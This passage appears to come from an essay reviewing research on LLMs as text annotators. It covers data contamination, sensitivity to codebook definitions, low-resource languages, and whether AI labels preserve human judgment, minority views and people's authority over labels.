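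*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) uses competing definitions of protest in this way. It measures how often a model's labels change when the definition is replaced and how often they change when it is only reworded. If the model is using the definition at all, replacing it should change more labels than rewording it does.

### Labels that a model could not have memorised

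If a model has memorised a share $c$ of the test labels and gets a share $a$ of the rest right, its measured accuracy is

$$c + (1-c)\,a$$

A model that has memorised 30% of the labels and gets 70% of the others right will score 79%. Crowdworkers who get 70% right will look nine points worse, although they would do just as well as the model on new texts.

Researchers can check for contamination directly, for example by giving a model the start of a test item and seeing whether it continues the text word for word. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) lists several such methods. These methods detect memorized text, but a model may have read a tweet without ever seeing how a coder labeled it, so testing against unpublished labels is safer.

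In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) tested GPT-4, then the strongest model available, on 27 tasks from 11 datasets. The datasets were in password-protected archives or came directly from their authors, so GPT-4 may have seen some of the texts but almost certainly not the labels. Pangakis and Wolken turned each task into a yes-or-no question, refined the prompt on 250 texts and tested it on another 1,000.

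They report precision, the share of texts the model put in a category that belonged there, and recall, the share of texts belonging there that it found. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Across 27 tasks | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Precision | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
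| Recall | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| F1 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

GPT-4's precision and recall were both above 0.7 on eight tasks, but at least one of the two was below 0.5 on nine others. On the worst task, about 97% of the texts that GPT-4 put in the category did not belong there. Even within one collection of political speeches, F1 ranged from 0.26 on one question to 0.81 on another.

A labeler can easily get a low F1 when a category is rare. If 10 of 1,000 texts belong to a category, and a labeler finds nine of them but also flags 50 others, its accuracy is 95% but its F1 is 0.26. A crowdworker who made the same mistakes would get the same score. Pangakis and Wolken did not have crowdworkers repeat the tasks, so their results show how unreliable GPT-4 could be, but not whether it was less reliable than a crowd. Crowdworkers had supplied the reference labels for six of the 27 tasks, so some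 of GPT-4's apparent errors may have been mistakes in those labels.

Noisy reference labels can't explain all of the low scores. Pangakis and Wolken also trained BERT, a much smaller, older language model, on 1,000 human labels per task. It predicted the remaining human labels better than GPT-4 did on 10 of the 14 tasks with enough data. So the human labels contained a consistent pattern that GPT-4's labels didn't reflect, perhaps a convention that the coders followed but never wrote down.

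Pangakis and Wolken think memorisation may have raised the scores in earlier studies. That is plausible, but their tasks also differed from the earlier ones in other ways, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference in scores came from memorisation.

### New papers without new human labels

Liu and Hou (2026), in *Aggregating Crowd of LLMs for Cost-Effective Data Annotation*, avoided contamination by using recent texts. Their benchmark, MORD, contains 12,277 segments from the abstracts of 1,500 research papers. Twelve small open-weight models classified each segment as background, purpose, method, finding or other.

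The paper is inconsistent about the dates. It describes the abstracts as coming from papers published after August 2024, but also reports that Liu and Hou selected those papers in August 2024. The newest of the twelve models came out in July 2024, and a model's training data has to end before its release, so if the papers first appeared in August or later, none of the models can have trained on them.

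But Liu and Hou used GPT-4's labels as the reference for these abstracts, which no person labeled, so the benchmark measures how closely small models match a larger one. All the models did worse in some fields, such as mathematics, but GPT-4 may have made more mistakes there too.

Liu and Hou compare the models with crowdworkers on a separate, older set of abstracts. On that set, crowdworkers were right 46.4% of the time, the twelve small models between 54.3% and 81.6%, and GPT-4 83.6%. These large differences suggest that specialist text is especially hard for crowdworkers. However, the older abstracts could have been in the models' training data, and Liu and Hou's other dataset, which is probably uncontaminated, has no crowdworker comparison.

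Nakamura and colleagues' study of 14 political science codebooks comes closer to answering this question. The models beat crowdworkers at matching new labels from three coders, which no model could have memorised. A model might have seen the original researchers' labels for some texts, but those would have been an imperfect guide to the new ones. Contamination is therefore unlikely to be the main reason models beat crowdworkers at applying codebooks.

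### Less common tasks and languages

A task can be familiar to a model even if its labels are new. Pangakis and Wolken found that GPT-4 did well on tasks that resembled summarising, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto was about the past, present or future. It did worse when it had to infer the context of a conversation or draw on cultural knowledge. They are cautious about generalising from this. Disagreement among the human coders may be part of the explanation, because GPT-4 also did badly on the tasks where they had agreed least.

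*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) varied how finely models had to classify the same news reports by what one political actor had done to another. When the prompt gave only the category names, the models averaged an F1 of 0.89 at choosing between cooperation and conflict, but 0.46 with 15 categories. A detailed codebook raised the 15-category average to 0.63.

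Some of those 15 categories follow rules that are hard to guess. If an activist announces a hunger strike, the correct label is "threaten". When he begins it, the label is "protest", and if he ends it after negotiations, it is "yield". An older program that applied a hand-built decision tree scored 0.82, so the reports contained enough information for a much better result. But 15 options also make the task harder for people, and He and colleagues did not test any human labelers. All four models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

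A language with little text online is a cleaner case of unfamiliarity, because that scarcity doesn't make the language harder for native speakers. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models, from GPT-3.5 to o1, on sorting 5,000 Bangla social media comments into five kinds of hateful content or "not hateful". None of the models is current. Three graduate students voted on each reference label.

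Many of the scores were poor. GPT-4o Mini, for example, had an F1 of 42% in the category about politicians. Some models also changed their labels when the prompt gave them a different identity. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 31% of the time when the identity changed from "journalist" to "not journalist".

It's unclear how much of this comes from Bangla itself, because the researchers deliberately chose overlapping categories. For example, they labeled a demand that someone be beaten with shoes as "violence", but it could also pass for "offensive" or "harmful". Every model they tried improved when they reduced the number of categories. Without matching English comments, the effect of the language can't be separated from the effect of the categories. The scores are also hard to reconcile. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model had an F1 of about 44% in part of the main test, but above 75% in a later test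 on comments about gender.

Hasan and colleagues conclude that none of the models was a "human-like" annotator. To qualify, a model had to score at least 85% on both F1 and chance-corrected agreement in the main labeling task, and also score highly for its explanations and its stability across prompts. They based the thresholds on 55 people who labeled 100 of the comments, but they don't compare the models' scores with a typical person's. They say people struggle to agree on this task, so an ordinary Bangla-speaking crowdworker might fail the same standard.

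*Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (2026), a summary from the *American Journal of Political Science*, is much more optimistic. It describes models as able to estimate parties' policy positions as well as experts "in virtually any language". The models' estimates differed from the experts' on decentralisation, where parties tend to avoid stating unpopular positions. An expert may know a party's position without finding it in the manifesto. Estimating a party's overall position from a long document is different from labeling short comments full of slang, so this result and the Bangla one could both be right.

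### When researchers redefine an ordinary word

The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, counts rallies in support of a person or cause. Another widely used codebook excludes supportive gatherings from its protest category. A model that applies its own definition of a protest will label these rallies the same way under both codebooks, so its labels will be wrong under at least one.

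Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, whose journal version came out in 2026, tested whether models use the definitions they receive. They ran several tests on small open-weight models, mainly with a codebook for political violence in Pakistan:

- They replaced the category names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", so that only the definitions could tell the model what each category meant.
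- They shuffled the names between definitions. If the definition of a riot now appears under "assassination", a model that follows the codebook should label a riot as an assassination.
- They added a note that a category did not apply to documents mentioning an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the documents. The model should reject the category only when both the note and the sentence are present.

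The models did worse when the category names were neutral or shuffled, and they did poorly on the elephant test. In one comparison, Mistral 7B was more accurate when given only the category names than when given definitions too. It also labeled a call for more education funding as support for welfare, even though the codebook excluded education from that category.

But the models could learn the researchers' categories from examples. The table shows Mistral 7B's F1 before and after extra training on thousands of human labels.

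| Codebook | Categories | Codebook only | After training on human labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Protests in the United States | 8 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Party manifestos | 142 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

He and colleagues repeated some of these tests with their 15 categories. When they shuffled the names, F1 fell to between 0.06 and 0.19, depending on the prompt. This suggests that the models followed the names and ignored the definitions, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the prompts still used some of the original names elsewhere, which gave the models conflicting instructions. People might also find it difficult to keep calling a protest a "mobilization".

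The results with neutral names are more encouraging. Prompts with definitions still gave F1 scores between 0.52 and 0.63, compared with 0.15 for prompts with only labeled examples. So these small models could use definitions when the names were uninformative, although a few original names remained in these prompts too. Their main weakness may be definitions that contradict a familiar name, which are common in social science.

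Reversing the order of the codebook entries changed 21.2% of the labels, even with the detailed codebook. Accuracy barely changed (61.9% before and 62.5% after), so about as many labels became right as became wrong. These changes look more like noise than bias, which makes them another exception to Lambert's rule of thumb that AI labels are low-noise.

Much larger models may follow definitions better, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on the Pakistan codebook in Nakamura and colleagues' study. But Halterman and Keith had released the texts and labels well before those models came out, so the models may have been trained on them. Repeating the tests with neutral and shuffled names on current models would be more convincing.

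Some apparent failures also come from the codebook. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) examined errors by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the same Pakistan codebook and on one for statements about European Union summits. They sorted the errors by whether the model had broken a clear rule, the reference label was doubtful, the rule was unclear, or the codebook gave no basis for a decision. They found incomplete or contradictory rules in both codebooks, and rewriting those rules reduced errors on new texts.

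A person might have noticed such a gap earlier. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2026) points out that human annotators ask questions about a vague concept, while a model can return plausible labels even if nobody has defined it. Research assistants have this advantage, but crowdworkers often have nobody to ask, so they may have to guess too.

### Does the gap between models and crowdworkers narrow?

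A fall in the model's accuracy on unfamiliar tasks says little by itself about whether to use crowdworkers. In this hypothetical example, the model loses 15 points in both unfamiliar tasks:

| | Familiar task | Unfamiliar task, equally hard for people | Unfamiliar task, easier for people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI labeler | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| Crowdworkers | 70% | 55% | 68% |
| Gap | 20 points | 20 points | 7 points |

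How much worse crowdworkers do on these tasks should depend on why the tasks are unfamiliar to the model. Crowdworkers gain nothing when test answers leak into a model's training data, so they should do no worse on tests that haven't leaked. A shortage of online text in their own language shouldn't hurt them either. The AI advantage should therefore shrink most in these two cases. It could grow in expert fields, because most crowdworkers know little about the subject while a model may have read a good deal about it. An unusual definition of a label is likely to make both less accurate.

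Tai and Li give an example of how much agreement can drop when coders have only written instructions. Trained coders using the codebook for European Union summits reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of practice and discussion. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The codebook didn't include what the trained coders had learned from each other, so a model given only the codebook would lack it too.

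Most tests on unfamiliar tasks measured only the models. Pangakis and Wolken, Halterman and Keith, and He and colleagues did not score crowdworkers, and Hasan and colleagues used people only to set thresholds. Amin and colleagues found that models' errors tended to rise for less common demographic groups, but had no human estimates for those groups. Liu and Hou compared models with crowdworkers on one kind of specialist text, but did not include a familiar task for comparison.

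Nakamura and colleagues measured both AI labelers and crowdworkers on 14 tasks, which allows a rough check. Six concern everyday topics, such as taxes and gun control. The other eight depend more on a scholar's definition. They chose one of these, climate change as a security issue, as a rare concept.

| Average alpha with the coders | Everyday topics | Concepts that scholars define |
|---|---:|---:|
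| Models | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Gap | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The AI labelers and the crowdworkers both did somewhat worse on the scholarly concepts, and the gap between them hardly changed. But how to divide the concepts into two groups is a matter of judgment, and the crowdworkers labeled only 20 texts per task, so even a considerable change in the true gap might not show up in these results.

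In a proper test, models and randomly assigned crowdworkers would label the same news reports under two equally clear definitions of protest, one ordinary and one unusual. Experts trained on each definition would supply new reference labels. The experts would need to agree with each other about equally well under both definitions, because otherwise the unusual one might simply be harder to apply.

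The most informative reports would be those whose labels differ between the definitions. Suppose 80 of 400 reports describe supportive rallies that count as protests only under the ordinary definition. A labeler that ignores the unusual definition but is otherwise perfect will get those 80 wrong and still score 80% overall. It will score zero on those 80 alone, and a crowdworker who reads the definition carefully could easily do better. To test the effect of language, researchers could translate the reports and recruit native speakers as crowdworkers.

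## Does a labeler that is better than the average human still pass on human judgment?

An AI labeler that overrules a crowdworker may still be passing on human judgment, since it learned from people and often works from rules that people wrote. But "passing on human judgment" can mean at least three things:

- Derivation. The labeler learned from text that people wrote or feedback that they gave.
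- Prediction. Its labels match what a stated group of people would say.
- Authority. People set the standard for the labels and can correct the labeler when it applies that standard wrongly.

Suppose an online comedy forum has to label every new joke "keep" or "remove". Each labeler in this table passes on human judgment in only one of these senses.

| Labeler | Derivation | Prediction | Authority |
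|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that applies its foreign developer's standards | Yes | No | No |
| A program that removes everything posted after 11 p.m. | No | Yes | No |
| A program that removes any joke naming someone on a list of local residents | No | No | Yes |

The late-night program matches members' votes only because the crude jokes happen to be posted late. Its programmer chose the hour for an unrelated reason, and members can't change it. Members adopted the rule about residents after a legal threat, and they can repeal it or reverse any removal. But if they voted on the jokes it removes one at a time, they would keep most of them.

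Derivation is the easiest condition to meet and the least informative. Every current AI labeler meets it by having learned from human text, even one that simply prefers the longer answer. The link to human judgment can also be remote, because a model may learn from another model's labels. The real dispute is therefore about prediction and authority.

### Predicting people or finding the truth

A labeler can be "better than the average human" at predicting what people think or at finding out what is true. *Towards Human-Level Text Coding with LLMs (2023)* makes a claim about prediction. In tests on policy documents about fatherhood, models made the same kinds of errors as human coders, but the models' labels were closer to the coders' labels overall. The paper calls the model "a more reliable mirror image of the average human annotation" than other humans are. The coders are still the standard,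 so the model's labels would be out of date if the coders all came to read the documents differently.

Törnberg's party-guessing test was about truth instead, because public records supplied the answers.

Predicting which answer most people prefer can conflict with choosing the correct one. Suppose a user asks whether lightning ever strikes the same place twice. One answer repeats the myth that it never does, and the other correctly says that it often hits tall buildings repeatedly. If 60% of people prefer the first answer, a labeler that predicts the majority will choose it, while one that chooses the correct answer will disagree with most people.

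Suppose that 20 of 100 questions involve myths like this, and that 90% of people answer each of the other 80 correctly.

| | Agreement with a randomly chosen person | Correct answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Another person | 76% | 80% |
| Labeler that predicts the majority | 84% | 80% |
| Labeler that knows the facts | 80% | 100% |

A developer who selects the labeler with the highest agreement will pick the one that repeats all 20 myths. That labeler scores eight points higher on agreement than a typical person but is no more accurate. The labeler that gets the facts right also beats a typical person on agreement, but its higher agreement isn't why it is useful.

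The same model could predict which answer people would prefer or judge which is correct. It should estimate that 60% of people would prefer the myth, but choose the other answer when prompted for the correct one. Many labeling prompts only tell the model to pick the "better" answer, which leaves unclear whether the developer wants a prediction of people's preferences or the correct answer.

The labeler that knows about lightning still learned about it from people who studied it and wrote about it. It passes on their knowledge instead of the crowd's belief. People also decided that the label should reward truth over popularity, so what the crowd believes has no bearing on whether the label is right.

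### When nobody can look up the answer

Many tasks seem to have a right answer that no public record contains. For these, Nakamura and colleagues object to assuming the human coder is right whenever a model disagrees. They doubt that human labels are error-free, citing work that includes a 2026 working paper by Bisbee and Spirling, *What to do when humans are no longer the gold standard*.

Their own proposal is to report a range. Let $\hat Y_i$ be 1 if the model finds the concept in text $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $A_i$ be 1 if the text is ambiguous. The true share of texts with the concept then lies between

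$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-A_i)\,\hat Y_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[(1-A_i)\,\hat Y_i + A_i\big]$$

Suppose 150 of 1,000 speeches are ambiguous and the model finds the concept in 300 of the 850 clear ones. The share of speeches containing the concept is then between 30%, if none of the ambiguous speeches count, and 45%, if they all do. Researchers judge the ambiguity of only a random sample of speeches, estimate it for the rest from how much several models disagree, and use the sample to correct that estimate.

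In this basic form, the range relies on the model being right about every clear text. Although researchers' labels are no longer the standard, the standard still depends on their judgment, because Nakamura and colleagues tell them to count a text as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out a defensible alternative reading, and the researchers decide what is defensible.

In a Federal Reserve discussion paper, Hansen (2026) tries to do without human reference labels. After preliminary checks meant to prevent circular reasoning, she tests whether a language model can reconstruct a passage from its labels without changing the meaning. She reports that, on news articles, this test identified cases where models caught economic meaning that human evaluators had missed. Good reconstruction suggests that the labels preserve the passage's meaning, but it doesn't establish that they follow the researcher's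 definition, since the labeler and the reconstructing model could both misinterpret that definition in the same way.

### An offensive joke

Suppose somebody posts a joke about a blind man on the comedy forum. The forum has 1,000 members, of whom 100 are blind. The joke offends 80 of the blind members and 180 of the other 900, so 26% of members object.

A good labeler could estimate all of these figures: 26% of members, 80% of blind members and 20% of the rest. It could easily do so better than one member, whose own reaction is a simple yes or no. But whether the forum should remove the joke also depends on how much each member's reaction should count. The joke probably stays if all reactions count equally, and probably goes if the people it mocks have a special claim. Someone still has to choose between these standards, however accurate the estimates are.

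Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that when users need to agree with a model's decisions, as in toxicity detection, developers should train and test the model on data that represent those users' preferences. This rules out a labeler with a foreign developer's standards. It doesn't settle how much weight the blind members should get, because they and the people who laughed are all users.

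If a joke can be wrong whatever anyone thinks of it, as some philosophers think, then a labeler could be better than the whole forum at judging it. But a developer could not confirm this, because they have no register of moral facts to check the labels against, like the one Törnberg had for party membership.

A labeler can improve on the members' first reactions, without claiming better values than theirs, by using facts they missed. Suppose the punchline depends on an old insult that many members didn't recognise, and that 300 who had no objection would object once they learned what it meant. The share of objectors would rise from 26% to 56%. A labeler that recognised the insult and reported 56% would look badly wrong against a poll of first reactions, but it would match the members' considered view, which is what they would think after learning the relevant facts and reflecting on them.

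The forum can check this by explaining the insult to a sample of members and asking them again. If they still don't mind the joke, the labeler was wrong about them. The members' judgment is still the standard, but the labeler is predicting what they would think when better informed.

### The case that it still relays human judgment

Much of what an AI labeler removes is error that crowdworkers themselves wouldn't want to keep, such as a click on the wrong button. Goldberg's equations were more accurate than most of the psychologists they modeled, partly because they left out each psychologist's inconsistency. Replacing a label also doesn't override any preference when the person had no opinion, as in the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues describe.

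This argument applies only to the changes that people would accept. Suppose a crowdworker and an AI labeler disagree about 100 jokes. She later sees both labels for each joke, without knowing which was hers, and chooses the AI's label for 70 and her own for the other 30. The AI's labels reflected her judgment better than her first answers did for the 70 jokes, but replaced her judgment with something else for the other 30.

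When a worker is asked to choose between her original label and the AI's, it matters that she isn't told which was hers, because most people in Wu's choice blindness experiment failed to notice when their choice had been swapped. Most comparisons of AI labelers and crowdworkers scored both against a reference label and did not ask the workers to make this choice. They can show that the AI labels were closer to the reference, but not how often the workers would have accepted them in place of their own.

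The other argument is that people write the principles. Suppose members write that jokes may mock powerful people but not disabilities. A labeler that applies this to 10,000 jokes, more consistently than any moderator could, is still applying the members' rule. There is some evidence that written rules can pass on human judgment in this way. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote an unclear codebook, several recent models' labels moved closer to those of human coders using the same new wording.

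But a written rule controls the labels only if the labeler follows it. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, ask whether models use human definitions or their own. The small models that Halterman and Keith tested often used the familiar meaning of a category's name instead of the written definition. Even a labeler that follows the rule has to fill gaps in it. For example, the members' rule doesn't say whether a joke about a politician's stammer mocks power or a disability. If nobody reviews such cases, the answer comes from the model's training.

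It also matters who wrote the rule. If a developer's employees write principles for millions of users, those principles reflect human judgment, but only that of a small group, and the users may not share it.

### Averages and minority views

The most direct objection is that a steady labeler erases minority views. Suppose the forum receives 1,000 jokes, each of which offends 26% of members. If one randomly chosen member labels each joke, about 260 jokes will be labeled "offensive". If three members vote on each joke, the number falls to about 168. An AI labeler that predicts perfectly but reports only the most likely label will label none of them "offensive".

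Human labels are noisier partly because different people give them, and this variety keeps minority views visible in the data. Majority votes among people also hide those views, so much of the problem comes from reporting only one label per item, whether people or a model supply it. A model avoids this problem if it reports the share of people who hold the minority view, here 26%, and it can also report the 80% share among blind members.

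Those percentages may not be right. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested how well four models from 2023 could represent 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States. Some answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. They instructed the models to answer from the perspective of each group.

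Some of the models' answers resembled outsiders' imitations of a group more than the group's own answers. When asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of the crowds at the border. On a question about what life is like for each group, Wang and colleagues compared four models on six measures of similarity, for a total of 24 comparisons per group. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. Their explanation is that online text seldom identifies its author's group, so text that mentions a group is often by someone outside it.

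The models also gave less varied answers than people did. When Wang and colleagues sorted 100 answers onto a five-point scale, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the points. Raising GPT-4's temperature made its answers more varied, but they turned into nonsense before they became as varied as people's. (People placed their own answers on the scale, while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers, which may account for part of the gap. Measures based on the text itself gave much the same result.)

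Wang and colleagues argue that newer models will probably have the same problem if they train in the same way, because the usual training loss rewards likely answers. That explanation seems incomplete. If 26% of people object to a joke and a model gives objection a probability of $p$, its expected loss is

$$-0.26\ln p - 0.74\ln(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest at $p = 0.26$, so minimizing it means matching the real proportions, not just choosing the majority's answer. Later training is a more likely cause of the narrowing. Wang and colleagues suspect it in the GPT models, and Amin and colleagues found that post-training made models' estimates much less variable. But safety training can't be the whole cause, because Wang and colleagues saw the same narrowing in a model whose developers had removed moralising answers from its training data.

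Wang and colleagues' results are milder for labeling. When the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to rewrite text more positively, speaking as a different group changed the answers very little, for people as well as models, and the models did not misportray the groups. They accept that replacing people may be permissible for some such tasks, for example when labeling a dataset by hand would cost too much.

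So the objection is strongest when a model speaks as a member of a group, and weaker when it estimates what share of the group would object. It still applies to those estimates, because models tend to be less accurate about small groups, whose views an overall average already hides. For the blind man joke, the forum could ask some of its 100 blind members.

### When people change their minds

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, raise the problem of value lock-in. A model is usually trained once, so its answers keep reflecting the attitudes of that time. They give the example of social media users, whose concerns about privacy shifted after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018. A model trained on earlier data would not have predicted the shift.

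Suppose a blind member describes how strangers shout such jokes at him in the street, and the share of members who object rises from 26% to 60%. A model that still predicts 26% now has a squared error of $0.34^2 \approx 0.116$. The expected squared error is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ for one member's label, 0.12 for the average of two, and 0.08 for the average of three. The outdated model is still more accurate than one member and about as accurate as two, but less accurate than three. Running the model again will never reveal that opinion has changed.

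One reply is that developers replace models often. Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, count four new versions of ChatGPT between July 2024 and March 2025. A developer can also add recent examples or a new rule to the prompt without retraining. Human labels become outdated too. The crowdworkers' choices in HH-RLHF date from 2022 at the latest and don't reflect any later changes in those workers' views.

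But frequent replacement doesn't guarantee that the labels follow public opinion. If a new version changes a tenth of the forum's labels, the cause could be a shift in what people write online or a new training method unrelated to jokes. The members can't tell which by looking at the labels. To find out, they would have to poll themselves, which would produce the human labels that the model was meant to replace.

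Agnew and colleagues class value lock-in and the neglect of minority views as practical obstacles that better technology might remove. But they think no improvement in the models can answer their main objection.

### Nobody asked them

Agnew and colleagues reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants with AI, including Gilardi and colleagues' study of ChatGPT as a text labeler and the original paper on Constitutional AI. Fourteen of the 16 mentioned speed or scale as a benefit. Agnew and colleagues argue that participation also gives people some power, because they can withhold their data, object, or drop out. If a model replaces them, that power passes to the developer or disappears, even if the model predicts their answers perfectly.

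They also argue that researchers lose some understanding. A researcher can interpret a person's rating of 2 out of 7 because she can imagine giving that rating herself. If an alien gave the same rating, she would have no reason to conclude that it disliked anything. How much this matters depends on the question. The labeler's inner life is irrelevant to "Does this speech mention taxes?", but "Does this joke offend you?" is about the labeler, and a model's "yes" doesn't mean that anyone took offence. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants (2024)* similarly concludes that models can complement human participants in behavioural research but can't replace them.

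Crowdworkers have little power to begin with. They apply a developer's guidelines for a small payment, usually without a say in those guidelines, and they aren't a representative sample of the people the labels affect. Agnew and colleagues acknowledge that organisations often use the word "participation" for arrangements in which people have no real influence. Most crowdwork would also fail their standard, so replacing crowdworkers with a model loses less than replacing a citizens' panel would. It still loses something, because workers who find a rule offensive can complain, refuse the task or tell a journalist.

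People may also prefer to hand the work over. Six of the 16 proposals note that using a model spares people from harm, such as having to read or write disturbing material. Agnew and colleagues accept that participants might want to give up their role, but say someone should ask them first. The forum could ask its members with a single vote on whether to let a model label jokes, on what terms, and with what right of appeal. That vote would give members authority over thousands of labels they never saw.

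Amin and colleagues make the strongest statistical case for using models to estimate group opinion, but they write that their results "clarify where statistical optimality and social legitimacy diverge". When the stakes are high or the question is one of values, they say, letting the affected people judge for themselves may matter more than accuracy. They also warn that a model whose estimates are consistent but wrong can entrench one picture of a group, and they recommend regular checks by people.

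This concession limits what any accuracy result can justify. Even if a pollster could predict a referendum to within a tenth of a percentage point, the vote would still be necessary, because voters have a right to decide the question. Few labeling tasks resemble a referendum, and marking the lightning myth as false doesn't require the public's consent. Consent matters more when a label determines what people may say, or which of several contested values a widely used assistant will favour.

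### A counterfactual test

To examine prediction and authority together, we can ask whether the labels would change if the relevant people changed their considered view, and by what route. "Considered" excludes slips and passing moods. "Relevant" has to refer to a specific group, such as the forum's members or its blind members, because the labels can change with one group's views but not the other's.

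There are at least four routes by which a new view could reach the labels:

| Route | Who can start it | What can block it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains a new model on recent text | The developer | The group writes too little online to affect the model |
| The developer collects new labels from the group and corrects the model | The developer | Nobody pays for them, or the sample leaves out part of the group |
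| Someone rewrites the rule in the prompt | Whoever controls the rule | The model keeps applying its old definition |
| Someone appeals against a label | Anyone with a right of appeal | The reviewer defers to the model |

Retraining is almost useless for the forum, since the opinions of 1,000 people are a tiny part of a model's training data. New labels would work if the forum collected them regularly. Rewriting the rule is quicker, and the forum can test this method before anyone's view has changed. To do so, the forum takes 200 old jokes, writes a trial rule that should change the labels of 40, and runs the labeler again. The members have real control if 36 of those 40 labels change and only five of the other 160 do. If only six of the 40 change, the rule has little effect on the labeler.

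An appeal works only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the model. A reviewer who sees the model's label first may just find reasons for it, much as some of Wu's participants explained choices they hadn't made. Having the reviewer label the joke before seeing the model's label would be safer.

Crowdworkers pass the test more easily in one respect, because a developer who asks new people will hear new views without having to know that anything has changed. This advantage lasts only while the developer keeps asking, and a set of crowd labels from 2022 fails the test just as fully as a model that nobody has updated since then. If the crowdworkers are not the relevant people, their labels may also reflect a change of mind in the wrong group.

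For factual labels, a labeler should fail the first half of the test. If everyone became convinced that lightning never strikes the same place twice, the labeler should still choose the correct answer, not the popular one. People can still have authority over such labels, because they decide what the labels are for. If the developer wanted to study what the public believes instead of training an assistant to tell the truth, the labeler should switch to the answer that repeats the myth.
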